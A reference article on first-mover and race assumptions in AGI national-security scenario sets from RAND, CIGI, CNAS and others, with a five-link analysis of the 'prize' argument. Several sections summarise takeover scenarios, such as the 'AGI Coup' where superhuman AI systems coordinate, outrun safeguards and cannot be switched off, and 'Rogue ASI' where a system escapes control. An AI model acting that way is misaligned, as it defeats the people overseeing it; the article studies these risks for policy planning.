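# Race and First-Mover Assumptions in National-Security Scenarios of Artificial General Intelligence

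## What AGI scenario sets are and what a first-mover advantage means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence (AI) that can do most or all intellectual tasks at human level. Several companies are openly trying to build it, and governments and the think tanks that advise them have begun to plan for the possibility that one of these companies succeeds. As part of that planning, organizations publish scenario sets, which are groups of contrasting imagined futures meant to help officials prepare. Many of these futures include the idea that the state that reaches AGI first gains a lead its rivals cannot close. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, written for the American policy research organization RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) describe this as the expectation of an "overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage". They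 see the expectation as a danger in itself because it drives an all-out race, while others accept it as an accurate forecast.

### Why planners imagine futures instead of forecasting them

Writers of scenario sets ask what a government would do if a given event happened, whether or not it is likely, rather than forecasting what will probably happen. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) describes the method as temporarily setting aside the search for the most likely outcome and deliberately including futures that look extreme today.

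On March 26, 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet, brought about 30 people together in Ottawa, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry. The organizers had picked three uncertainties: how fast AI will improve, how reliably people will be able to control it, and how many developers will be at the frontier and how far apart they will be. Different combinations of these produced five scenarios for 2030, ranging from one in which progress stalls to one in which AI far beyond human ability escapes control. The participants then discussed what each scenario would mean for national security.

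*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, RAND, 2025) describes eight futures along two axes: how far a few actors control AGI development, and who gains power from it. The team drew on assumption-based planning, an older RAND technique in which analysts write down the assumptions behind a plan and then choose signposts (observable events that would warn them that an assumption is failing). They also tested their drafts in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, some of them former policymakers.

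The argument for using scenarios is that AGI leaves forecasters with little to count. Planners had the same problem when nuclear weapons were new, because no past war resembled the one they had to prepare for. Scenarios could at least supply what the futurist Herman Kahn called "ersatz experience", a phrase that Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) uses when comparing the two methods. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in the foreword to a 1962 book on Pearl Harbor that planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". Pavel and colleagues cite this warning, and they chose their eight futures for the size of the consequences, accepting that some might be unlikely.

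*Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (Tetlock and Scoblic, 2021) distinguishes scenario planners, who deal in plausibility, from forecasters, who deal in probability. It argues that scenarios often give too broad a picture to guide a decision, while forecasts give too narrow a one, and proposes combining the two. Readers can also mistake a scenario without a probability for evidence. A vivid scenario in which the first state to build AGI dominates the rest does not show that this would happen, because its writers may have assumed the dominance from the start. Pavel and colleagues openly assume that AGI is possible and transformative, and they warn that the scenarios lose value if their assumptions prove false.

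RAND is among the most active producers of this material. It launched an initiative on the geopolitics of AGI in December 2023 (Mitre and Predd, *On the Geopolitics of AGI*). On its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* page, RAND reports hundreds of simulations for policymakers, executives and academics. Operating income and philanthropic gifts fund the center, and RAND states that donors have no influence on its findings. Governments also write scenario sets. In June 2026 the British Government Office for Science (GO-Science) published *AI Scenarios 2030*, which it made with the country's AI Security Institute and technology ministry. GO-Science wants departments to use the set as a shared baseline for testing policy, and says the scenarios are not predictions.

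Tabletop exercises, in which participants role-play their response to a scripted crisis, are closely related to scenario sets. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of an exercise called Two Moonshots, in which participants advise the US president. They first learn from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend US$200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company asks for government support, saying it has crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI. Participants' recommendations depended heavily on what they took AGI to be. Those who thought it conferred a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about the technology's safety were more willing to give up some advantage over China to reach an understanding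 with the country.

### AGI and superintelligence

These judgments depend on how AGI is defined, and definitions vary considerably. RAND Europe (2025) defines it as matching or exceeding humans in most economically useful cognitive work. For Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, AGI can replace human thinking on most or all tasks that matter to an economy or a military. Pavel and colleagues require it to perform every intellectual task that humans can. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, go further and require it to equal the most competent humans in every cognitive field. A system that handled accounting, programming and logistics as well as an ordinary professional might meet RAND Europe's definition but would not meet theirs.

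Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) each used their own definition of AGI in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. Their editors found that the definitions shared the idea of a system that performs a general range of valuable tasks at or above human level, with some autonomy. The editors found no common definition of the "race", although several contributors had in mind a competition for an unspecified weapon that AGI would make possible.

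Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms humans in nearly every field. The separate term is needed because the more dramatic claims about power usually concern superintelligence, even where the writer says AGI. AGI could lead to superintelligence through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research, build better successors, and so speed up the research again. If that happened quickly, the gap between AGI and superintelligence would hardly matter to a planner. If it took decades, a state could have AGI for a long time without anything like the power the dramatic claims describe.

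As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available systems carry out long tasks on their own and often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI also writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. Whether such systems are close to AGI, or already there, depends on where the threshold is set, and Mitre and Predd allow that the threshold may be "unknowable".

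### First-mover advantage and decisive advantage

A first-mover advantage is the extra benefit a state gains by reaching AGI before its rival. Abraham and colleagues measure it as the gap between what the first state gets and what the second gets. In their model, the second state still gains something because it can adopt the technology once it exists. They list influence over technical standards, access to new markets, diplomatic leverage and military strength among the possible benefits of being first. A state could have all of these and still be unable to coerce its rival.

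A decisive advantage is a lead so large that rivals can no longer resist the leader's will. The strongest form comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable" an actor "to achieve complete world domination". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote this definition and explain the usual reasoning for how AGI would produce such a lead: AGI automates most labor, many AGI systems working together speed up technology and growth, and economic and technological superiority turns into military superiority.

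Advocates of racing rarely use Bostrom's phrase. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has written of "robust military superiority". Mateusz also cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee whose 2024 essay did much to popularize the race argument, and who wrote of a decisive economic and military advantage. Mateusz treats all of these as the same thing, which seems too quick. A country can be militarily superior to another and still fail to impose its will, as Mateusz's own examples of Vietnam and Afghanistan show. How much advocates have to prove therefore depends on which kind of lead they claim.

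### Two dilemmas

Two ideas from the study of conflict appear throughout this literature, and writers often run them together.

In a security dilemma, one state's steps to protect itself make others less secure, so they respond in kind, even if neither side wants a fight. Abraham and colleagues, drawing on the political scientist Robert Jervis, add that the dilemma is worst when outsiders cannot tell defensive from offensive capabilities. AI fits that description well because the same data center could train a model for hospitals or one for planning cyberattacks, and a satellite photograph of the building would look the same either way.

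The prisoner's dilemma is a game about incentives that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950 and the mathematician Albert Tucker named. Police question two suspects in separate rooms. Each gets a lighter sentence by betraying the other, whatever the other does. So both betray, and both end up worse off than if they had kept silent. In the AGI version, the suspects are two governments, and betrayal means speeding up AGI development at the expense of safety. Each government might prefer that both go carefully, but each does better by hurrying, whatever the other does.

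Better information can ease a security dilemma, because part of the fear comes from misreading the other side. In a prisoner's dilemma, the two sides may betray each other even if they understand each other perfectly. They need something that changes the rewards or lets each respond to the other's earlier actions to escape it. Rivals face a prisoner's dilemma over AGI only if the gain from being first outweighs the dangers of haste.

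### Five links in the prize assumption

The argument that the first state to develop AGI gains an advantage, and that a state must therefore race for it, combines at least five separate claims. This breakdown is original to this reference.

1. **A recognizable threshold.** There is a point at which AI becomes AGI, and governments can tell when someone has reached it.
2. **A clear first state.** One state gets there alone and ahead of the others.
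3. **Quick conversion into power.** That state turns AGI into military and economic strength before its rivals can react.
4. **A lead that lasts.** Rivals cannot copy, steal or rebuild what the leader has in time to matter.
5. **A rival seeking the same prize.** Another state is trying to get AGI first, for the same purpose.

Other writers divide the argument differently. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it while competitors do not confers a decisive strategic advantage, that national security depends on who holds that advantage, and that some other actor is racing or will race. The second makes explicit a condition left implicit in the five links, that the winner can control what it has built. Mateusz distinguishes three claims: that such an advantage is possible in principle, that the United States could get it soon enough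 to justify the investment, and that racing remains the best policy once other countries have reacted.

A hypothetical case shows why each link matters. Suppose an American company announces AGI in March, and its Chinese competitors seem to be six months behind. If there is no recognizable threshold for AGI, the March system is a little better than February's, Chinese laboratories have something similar under another name, and nobody can say who won or when. If the threshold is clear but a Chinese laboratory crosses it in the same week, no single state gets the advantage of being first. If the United States really is alone in March but needs three years to test new weapons and build factories for them, its six-month lead ends before it produces a decisive advantage.

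Next, suppose that conversion is fast but China still catches up in September. The United States has had a profitable half-year, which is only a first-mover advantage. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) explores this possibility with economic simulations and finds two patterns. Either the spread of technology and other balancing forces erode an early lead, or feedback passes a critical level and even a modest lead compounds into dominance. Finally, suppose that China never sought AGI as a prize and put its money into using ordinary AI in factories. The United States might still gain a great deal from AGI, but it would have had no rival to beat and could have spent more time on safety.

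The conclusion requires all five links to hold. A planner who gave each link an 80 percent chance, and treated them as independent, would put the whole chain at about one in three. But the links are not independent, because an intelligence explosion would make a clear first state, quick conversion and a lasting lead all more likely. That is why so much of the disagreement is about whether one will happen.

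### The assumption in official documents

Mateusz dates the rise of the race argument to 2024, and by the end of that year it had official backing in Washington. Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China. On November 19, the commission sent lawmakers its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners had voted for. Its first recommendation is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners wanted the government to be able to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-center companies, and they wanted the secretary of defense to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which marks an order as a top national priority.

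The Commission described AGI as "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" and added that such systems would outdo the sharpest human minds at every task. That addition brings the definition close to superintelligence, so the program would race toward something well beyond what RAND Europe, for example, means by AGI.

Commissioner Michael Kuiken explained the thinking to Axios (2025) in February 2025, calling it "critical for the United States to be the first mover." He said Washington should assume China could surprise it at any time, without waiting for the intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than expected. This may be a prudent rule for acting under uncertainty, but it does not establish that a rival is pursuing the same goal. Asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged that there were risks but said he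 would rather have the American government hold the capability than the Chinese.

The White House adopted the language of a race in July 2025. *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (2025) says in its introduction that the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and must win it as it won the space race. The government's web page for the plan adds the aim of turning the present American lead into "an enduring global alliance". The prize is defined more loosely than the Commission's. According to the introduction, whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits, but it gives no threshold for winning. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race needs a defined end state, and remark that there is no such thing as a GDP race. Having the largest AI ecosystem is more like having the largest GDP than landing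 on the Moon, because a country that leads one year can fall behind the next.

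## How the scenario sets build in a race and a prize

Scenario writers can test the prize assumption by making it true in one future and false in another, and to some extent they do. But before they write any of the stories, they have to decide how the futures will differ and what will count as a good result. If they grade each future by its effect on one country's power, readers will compare the futures on that basis too, whatever happens in the individual stories.

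### RAND's grid

The clearest example is the set of eight futures that Pavel and colleagues published in July 2025, arranged in a table with two rows and four columns. The row for centralized development is labeled "One actor leads AGI development", and the row for decentralized development is labeled "Multiple actors tightly race to develop AGI".

That second label is narrower than the idea behind it. When Pavel and colleagues explain the axis, they say that development could be decentralized because nations and organizations collaborate openly, and that a formal coalition could centralize it. If the American and Chinese governments shared safety research and moved at an agreed pace, there would be more than one developer but no tight race. The table has no row for this case.

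The columns divide the futures by how AGI affects national power. It empowers the United States, empowers American adversaries, disempowers both, or never arrives because something halts its development. Pavel and colleagues measure power in relative terms, comparing each side's position before and after AGI. They also consider a fifth end state, in which the United States and its adversaries gain in proportion to each other and pull away from the rest of the world. They give it no column because they say such gains often favor one side, and they say they cover it to varying degrees in the two columns where one side gains.

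This choice is reasonable if the only question is who ends up ahead, but it leaves out much that a government might care about. If AGI doubled incomes in both countries and left the military balance unchanged, that outcome would have no obvious place in the table. In the future called Cold War 2, the United States and China build roughly equivalent AGI and end up at rough economic and military parity. Pavel and colleagues list it among the futures that empower American adversaries. This fits their definition, since China starts behind and finishes level, but a reader who looks only at the table will take parity for a defeat.

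RAND's earlier *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023) divided the futures differently, by who controls AI: American companies, the American government, Chinese organizations that surprise the world with a breakthrough, or an international consortium of governments, companies and researchers. An arms race appears there as a possible result of policy. If Washington takes over AI development, other governments may start their own programs for fear of being left behind. The experts consulted in 2023 thought China highly unlikely to produce a major new advance, although it might do better than the United States at applying existing technology.

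The drafts that RAND showed its interviewees for the 2025 set centered on a different question, whether humans manage to govern AGI. Pavel and colleagues print these drafts in an appendix. Success meant either a "New Renaissance" of discovery under effective controls or a decision to stop. Failure meant that AGI dominated, that nonstate actors used it to weaken states, or that one country or alliance seized it and left everyone else behind. The drafts thus treated national dominance as a failure of governance, whereas the final eight scenarios omit the New Renaissance and include American dominance as one of two futures that favor the United States.

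The team made these revisions after the interviews and more reading, but does not explain why it dropped that future. It reports that the experts it interviewed were generally averse to treating the outcome as the United States "winning" or "losing", and expected a large transformation with very mixed effects. The final columns partly reflect this, because they allow for both sides to lose power and for AGI never to arrive, but they do not allow for both sides to gain.

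### The individual futures

The stories in the table vary much more than a reader would guess from its labels. Only the New '90s needs all five links of the prize assumption. In this future, American companies reach AGI in close partnership with their government. The technology favors attackers, partly because it is much better at finding security holes in software than at fixing them, so Washington takes direct control instead of letting it spread. Other countries reach AGI more than a year later and are years behind in putting it to use. American AGI speeds up research in materials, biology and manufacturing, and the resulting growth adds to the country's military strength. Pavel and colleagues write that the United States builds its influence "as the first mover in AGI development".

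The New '90s scenario depends on the lead lasting, and the paper is vague about what would sustain it. It might be export controls on chips, security good enough to stop theft, or foreign developers' failure to find a method that needs less computing power. The paper also assumes that AGI does what its makers intend and does not undermine the state's own legitimacy. It concedes that historical analogies for this future are weaker and offers two: the United States after the Cold War and Britain early in the industrial revolution. Both of those leads had built up over decades, while the lead in the New '90s begins at a little over a year.

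The United States also gains the advantage in the scenario called Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads, but for different reasons. Companies and laboratories in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all develop AGI, so no state is clearly first. Defensive military uses keep pace with offensive ones, and the military balance does not shift suddenly. The United States pulls ahead because its companies, universities and defense organizations adopt AGI quickly, and because it works with its allies to keep chips and data from China and Russia. Without these, China and Russia cannot make full use of their own breakthroughs. The United States needs its allies for this because it does not control the chip supply chain alone. Pavel and colleagues assume a recognizable threshold, fast conversion and a competing rival here. The advantage comes much more from using AGI well and having the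 chips to run it than from developing it first.

They also doubt that such a lead would last. A fast follower, a state that lets another lead and then quickly copies the result, might get all the benefits that matter, or a shortage of computing power might stop it from catching up. They say it is unclear whether technical leadership, control of chips or both would be enough. They concede a lot here about a future that, by their account, many policymakers and technologists hope for. If following is nearly as good as leading, a government gives up little by going more slowly.

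China wins in Authoritarian Advantage. Pavel and colleagues place this scenario in the row where one actor leads AGI development, but they never describe China reaching AGI first. China leads in commercializing the technology and building it into daily life. It sells surveillance systems and infrastructure across Latin America, Africa and the Middle East, and it replaces low-skilled workers with machines. The United States struggles with unemployment, disinformation and the costs of bringing manufacturing home. Again, no state is clearly first to AGI, and converting the technology into power depends on a country's type of government.

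Part of the reasoning is that dictators' subordinates have long told them what they want to hear. Pavel and colleagues suggest that AGI might solve this problem by being "inherently loyal and presumably truthful". This is a large assumption, and in the next future in their table, the AGI Coup, AGI systems are neither loyal nor truthful.

Cold War 2 has a race but no prize, because no state is clearly first and no lead lasts. China and the United States try to deny each other research and resources, and both fail. Their rivalry drives events. Neither believes it can let the other gain a competitive advantage, so each develops AGI as fast as it can. Because AGI stays expensive, only large companies and states can build it, which keeps the contest between two powers. They compete for influence by locking other countries into their own systems, while disputes over Taiwan and the South China Sea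 and the spread of autonomous weapons raise the risk of war. Both governments bear the burdens of racing but end up about where they might have if they had moved more slowly, with less coordination on safety.

The Wild Frontier removes even the two leading powers. AGI turns out to be cheap and easy to build, or developers release it openly, or thieves copy the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained system). Companies, criminals and political radicals all acquire it, and governments exhaust their resources dealing with them. States remain rivals because they still want AGI for military advantage, but being first brings no real advantage because nobody can keep the technology from spreading. AGI does turn into power quickly, and much of that power goes to people outside government.

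In the AGI Coup scenario, the prize goes to the machines. Companies and states race ahead, and the more cautious among them fall behind. Companies use AI to speed up AI research until their systems are clearly superhuman, and their hastily built safeguards fail. The systems coordinate with one another and become so essential that people cannot switch them off. Pavel and colleagues say they do not try to work out how such a coup would happen. But the scenario does show why the prize depends on a condition that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum spell out, that the winner can control what it has built. Without that control, the race causes a disaster and no company or state gets the prize.

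In Mushroom Cloud Computing, the last of the eight scenarios, Chinese leaders see the American lead growing while export controls cut them off from advanced chips. Fearing that they will fall behind for good, they may threaten or use force against Taiwan. Pavel and colleagues compare this with Japan's reasoning before Pearl Harbor, but note that China, unlike prewar Japan, has nuclear weapons and deep ties to the world economy, both of which might restrain it. They add that perceptions of AGI's strategic value could drive the conflict, regardless of what AGI can actually do.

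This scenario requires the United States to have a visible lead and China to want one too. The lead does not have to convert quickly into a lasting advantage, as long as Beijing expects it to. The same belief was enough to make participants more aggressive in the Two Moonshots exercise that Predd and colleagues ran. China's gamble also requires that an attack on a few key points in the AI supply chain would stop the American program. If it would not, Pavel and colleagues think it more likely that many actors get AGI.

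In their conclusion, they call investment in American leadership in AI research, development and talent "a foundational strategy across multiple favorable scenarios". This follows partly from how they built the table. They count a future as favorable when the United States gains relative power, so a policy of staying ahead is bound to look good in those futures. Their advice to build alliances around shared principles and to develop safety measures depends less on this scoring. They say the safety measures may be necessary whatever happens in geopolitics.

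### A larger prize, with more doubt about it

Cass-Beggs and da Mota started from three axes for the scenarios that the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) and Canada's Privy Council Office took to their workshop in Ottawa. The axes were the pace of AI progress, human control and the number of leading developers, which gave 30 combinations. National advantage was not an axis. They favored the more extreme combinations, which they considered more challenging and more neglected. Three of the five they picked involve superintelligence.

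When a prize does appear in this set, it is far bigger than anything in RAND's. Cass-Beggs and da Mota skip the stage at which AI merely matches humans. They expect it to be brief because the owner of one such system could run many copies at high speed and reach superintelligence almost at once. They then assume, without argument, that whoever controls a superintelligence has "effective omnipotence over any actor that does not". This assumption also removes the period in which a leading state would have to test weapons, build factories and persuade its own agencies to change how they work, when many of the ordinary limits on turning technology into power would apply.

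The Hyperpower scenario takes the first-mover assumption to its conclusion. One company or government builds the first controllable superintelligence, uses it to build better ones, and sabotages its competitors so that they never catch up. This is what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, though the scenario doesn't use the term. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think such a lead could begin when a project with a great deal of computing power automates AI research and makes decades of progress in a few months.

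They treat the result as dangerous, even for the country that wins. The main risk they list is "global tyranny". A small group inside the winning company or government could take over the system for its own purposes, and existing checks and balances might not stop it. They think whichever faction controlled the first superintelligence would probably end up controlling both the government and the AI companies. Which state gets there first then matters less than it seems, because an American victory could leave most Americans with no more say than anyone else.

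Cass-Beggs and da Mota also doubt that people could control a superintelligence, and they consider control highly unlikely if the technology arrives soon. They include controllable superintelligence in their scenarios because some companies and policymakers are aiming or hoping for it. The two scenarios with a winner therefore depend on the condition they find least believable.

The other is hypercompetition, in which at least two superintelligences arrive at about the same time. This happens because several developers have enough energy, chips, data and talent, because spies or hackers obtain model weights and other designs, and because nobody is sure enough of a lead to attack the others first. In one version, the American and Chinese governments each run a superintelligence. Even if one system is slightly more capable, neither side can count on defeating the other without serious damage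 to itself. The outcome might be a stable standoff between the two powers, although Cass-Beggs and da Mota see a high risk of war before things settle.

The leader therefore has total power only over those without a superintelligence, and a rival that builds one soon enough is reasonably safe. A state's gain from being first depends on how long it is alone and whether it is willing to use that time to stop everyone else. For example, a leader that spent a three-month head start on medical research would gain very little strategic advantage.

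In another version of Hypercompetition, the main competitors are companies rather than states. Five companies have superintelligence, two of them American, two Chinese and one from another country. Their executives care less about national power than politicians do, and governments either leave the companies alone or have come under their influence. A US planner who thinks only about beating China would be badly prepared for this version, since two of the dangerous actors are American companies.

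The scenario Rogue ASI (artificial superintelligence) resembles RAND's AGI Coup. The most careful companies build safe systems but lose to competitors willing to cut corners, and one of those competitors' systems escapes control. Its developer gains nothing from being first, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota tell governments to think of the AI itself as the enemy in this case.

The remaining two scenarios stop short of AGI and mostly lack the prize. In AI Stall, progress nearly stops. Military uses of AI widen the gap between the leading AI powers and everyone else, but do not significantly change the balance between the superpowers. In Precarious Precipice, progress continues until it meets obstacles just below AGI. Countries that adopt AI fastest leap ahead of others in wealth and possibly in military power. Most of the advantage comes from wide use of AI, as in two of RAND's futures, but a sudden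 advance, such as a way to find an opponent's mobile nuclear missiles, could still upset the balance between major powers.

Precarious Precipice is also the scenario that events have tested most. In the scenario, by 2030 AI agents complete coding and engineering tasks that take an expert hours or days. Public systems already often do this in software. Governments may therefore have less time to prepare for such a world than the scenario's date suggests, although the obstacles just below AGI could still be real.

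### Phases instead of outcomes

In August 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes. Stokes is deputy director of the center's Indo-Pacific program and was a national security official in the Obama administration. He asked what choices Washington and Beijing would face as AGI came closer, and divided the process into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI; one is on the cusp of it; one has it and the other does not; and both have it.

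In this arrangement, a lead may be temporary. The closing phase, in which both powers have AGI and still have to deal with each other, covers much of what RAND's table has no column for. Stokes gives equal standing to the possibility that the second state catches up and the possibility that only one state has AGI, without assuming that the second state always catches up.

Stokes makes no judgment about whether or when AGI will arrive. He asks readers to suppose that it is imminent or already exists, and reasons from there. News coverage made his analysis sound more certain than it is. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, wrote that Stokes starts by assuming AGI is inevitable.

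Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance. A state would gain wealth or influence only by applying AGI to particular valuable tasks more cheaply than it could do them by other means. CNAS warns that turning AGI into wealth or influence might sometimes fail entirely. An AGI that designed an excellent submarine would not help much if the shipyards were full for the next eight years.

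He proposes five ways in which AGI could shift the balance between the two countries, and discusses the limits of each. It could raise economic growth and productive capacity, give one side more influence over the world's information, supply new military capabilities, or have later political effects. It could also escape human control on a large scale, so building AGI could weaken a state as well as strengthen it.

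The threshold is also in doubt. Stokes notes that the phases might blur together if AGI's emergence is "neither discrete nor observable". That would be a serious problem because the right policy depends heavily on the phase. There is time for diplomacy while both countries are still some way off, but some of the options are drastic if a rival is about to succeed. Wilkins quotes a passage in which a "laggard state" tries to sabotage the leader's AGI systems by infiltration or cyberattack, and reports that Stokes wants the United States to prepare for possible military strikes on Chinese data centers. A government that misjudged the phase could start a war over a system that was little better than the previous one.

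Two of CNAS's recommendations rest on opposite guesses about how long a lead would last. One is to run an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The other is to prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first. Stopping China is most urgent if a Chinese lead would be permanent, while stealing AGI is useful only if the United States could still catch up. A government unsure which is true might sensibly prepare for both. But if theft has a good chance of working, a military strike becomes much harder to justify.

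Stokes is least consistent about the rival. His sequence opens with both states pursuing AGI and has no phase in which only the United States does. Yet he thinks AGI is rising among Beijing's priorities but has not become the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley, and may never become one. If he is right, Washington could be racing alone in the opening phase and would be unable to tell this from the sequence.

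### The three sets compared

The table scores each set on the five links. A link is "assumed" if the writers rely on it without arguing for it, "questioned" if they doubt it or vary it from one future to the next, and "absent" if they leave it out.

| Link | Pavel and colleagues | Cass-Beggs and da Mota | CNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recognizable threshold | Assumed | Assumed, but at superintelligence | Questioned: AGI may emerge gradually or unseen |
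| A clear first state | Questioned: several developers in half the table | Questioned: two may arrive together, or a company may win | Assumed: two of the four phases depend on it |
| Quick conversion into power | Assumed, though the power may go to nonstate actors or machines | Assumed for any superintelligence that people can control | Questioned: conversion may be costly or fail |
| A lead that lasts | Questioned: a fast follower may do as well | Questioned: holds in Hyperpower, fails in Hypercompetition | Questioned: both states may end up with AGI |
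| A rival seeking the same prize | Assumed | Assumed where states run the projects, absent where companies do | Questioned in the reading of China, assumed in the phases |

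## How the scenario sets show cooperation and mutual restraint

Mutual restraint means that rivals each hold back AI development provided the other does too. If it could work, governments would have an alternative to racing, and it would matter much less whether the first state to reach AGI gains a lasting advantage. The scenario sets contain a fair amount on how restraint could break down, but very little on what it might look like or what states would have to give up, which planners would also want to know.

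### The Corked Bottle

Only one of RAND's eight futures contains an arms-control agreement between the United States and China. Pavel and colleagues call it the Corked Bottle. It starts with an accident, such as a large AI malfunction that damages critical infrastructure. The accident frightens governments into signing a treaty that requires them to restrict AGI development and let international monitors watch their data centers.

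Both powers then cheat on the treaty by continuing to fund powerful AI because the possible advantage is so large, although partial compliance slows the work considerably. Verification is patchy, so each suspects the other and watches for signs of a violation, such as a run of scientific breakthroughs or a sudden change in economic growth. Their armed forces also want AGI but struggle to test it well enough to trust it. When the scenario ends, both powers are considering whether to break the treaty openly and pursue military dominance, or to use systems bordering on AGI in peacetime operations.

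If the accident comes early enough to matter and AGI remains expensive or difficult to build, as Pavel and colleagues assume, the treaty's restrictions work fairly well against everyone except the great powers and keep AGI away from criminals and terrorists. The two powers also move more slowly than they otherwise would. A government that feared accidents more than coming second might prefer this future to most of the other seven. But Pavel and colleagues stress its fragility, describing a prisoner's dilemma that is stable for now but always close to "mutual destruction".

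Pavel and colleagues place the Corked Bottle among futures in which AGI development halts, although in this scenario it only slows and goes partly underground. Development did stop in the draft they showed their interviewees. The interviews may explain why the treaty in the final version doesn't stop it completely. The experts generally doubted that international governance was feasible, mainly because national interests conflict and the technology moves quickly. But some wanted a "CERN for AI", modeled on the European physics laboratory, which would bring AGI development into one multilateral body. None of the eight futures includes such a body.

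The historical comparisons are also less discouraging than the story. Pavel and colleagues liken the monitoring to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, but that treaty requires inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons, whereas a treaty on AGI would need inspectors inside the two leading powers. Under their other comparison, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American and Soviet inspectors did visit each other's sites, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. Despite the breach, the treaty led rivals to give up a whole class of weapons for a long period and verify each other's compliance.

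The only other halted future is Mushroom Cloud Computing, in which China threatens or starts a war over Taiwan. So none of the eight futures shows rivals agreeing on a limit and keeping to it. Cooperation succeeds in Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads, but only among allies. American and European regulators work out a common approach that gets AGI into both markets quickly and denies it to their adversaries. In their conclusion, Pavel and colleagues use this future to illustrate how successful governance depends on "trust between major powers", though the powers that trust each other in it are all on the same side.

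Their commentary on Cold War 2 goes a little further, suggesting that Washington and Beijing could be more open about how they develop AGI and could use Track Two diplomacy (unofficial talks between experts outside government). But this is advice to policymakers, and nobody in the scenario follows it.

### Agreements in the other sets

Cass-Beggs and da Mota put cooperation at the center of their advice. They want governments to prevent anyone from building AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable. Every government with jurisdiction over a leading AI company would probably have to take part. If the United States and China refuse, they advise other countries to lay the groundwork for agreements that the two could join later.

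Cooperation and mutual restraint appear almost entirely in the lists of policy responses that accompany the scenarios, not in the scenarios themselves. For example, readers learn how two states with superintelligence might stumble into war, and then that international cooperation could reduce the danger. They never see two governments sign an agreement and try to follow it, so they cannot judge what would strain it.

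There are two brief exceptions. In one version of Hyperpower, several governments jointly control the only superintelligence through an international organization. This version is only one line in a list, but a footnote presents shared control as a safeguard against takeover by a single faction. If rival military powers share control, each can threaten to retaliate when another tries to seize the system. Even citizens of an established democracy might then be safer than if their government alone held the technology.

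The other exception is in two footnotes to Precarious Precipice. In the main story, technical obstacles stop progress just below AGI. In the footnotes' variant, governments deliberately stop it there through a coordinated global ban. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think such a ban would be hard to maintain. If it held, they say, the world could be highly prosperous and much less precarious than in the main story, where one discovery could restart progress at any time. This variant is the closest their set comes to lasting restraint, and may be the best outcome they describe. But the footnotes leave out who would inspect whom and what would happen to a country that broke the ban.

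In his study for CNAS, Stokes warns against choosing either "unmanaged competition or unrealistic cooperation". He expects constant tension between rivalry and the need for some coordination, and wants policymakers to manage it. This is sensible, but the hard part is deciding which kinds of cooperation are realistic, and his recommendations answer that only in part. He wants diplomatic channels with both allies and China that cover the possible arrival of AGI. He also wants a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of the most advanced systems. Washington would find this useful for watching a competitor, and would need much the same thing to check compliance with a treaty. However, none of his four phases includes an agreement between the United States and China to stop short of AGI.

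*The future of AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), has five scenarios with two endings each, and rivals adopt the same limit on AI in one ending of the scenario Plateau. In that ending, an American company openly releases a capable AI agent with safeguards against malicious retraining. A research collective defeats the safeguards in December 2027, and hackers then attack retailers, logistics networks and local governments. The United States, the European Union and China hastily pass matching laws against the open publication of any model whose training took more than 10^26 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

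The limit applies only to publishing models, and companies go on to sell more powerful closed ones. The largest models in the scenario had already passed 10^27 operations by mid-2026, more than ten times the threshold. Rivals might agree to the limit because the hackers threaten all of them, the ban doesn't restrict any government's own program, and nobody can publish a model secretly.

Rivals also become calmer in the main Plateau story, this time without an agreement. Relations between the United States and China remain tense, but governments stop racing and talk of an AI arms race fades because policymakers and defense analysts no longer believe that AI will give anyone a decisive military edge.

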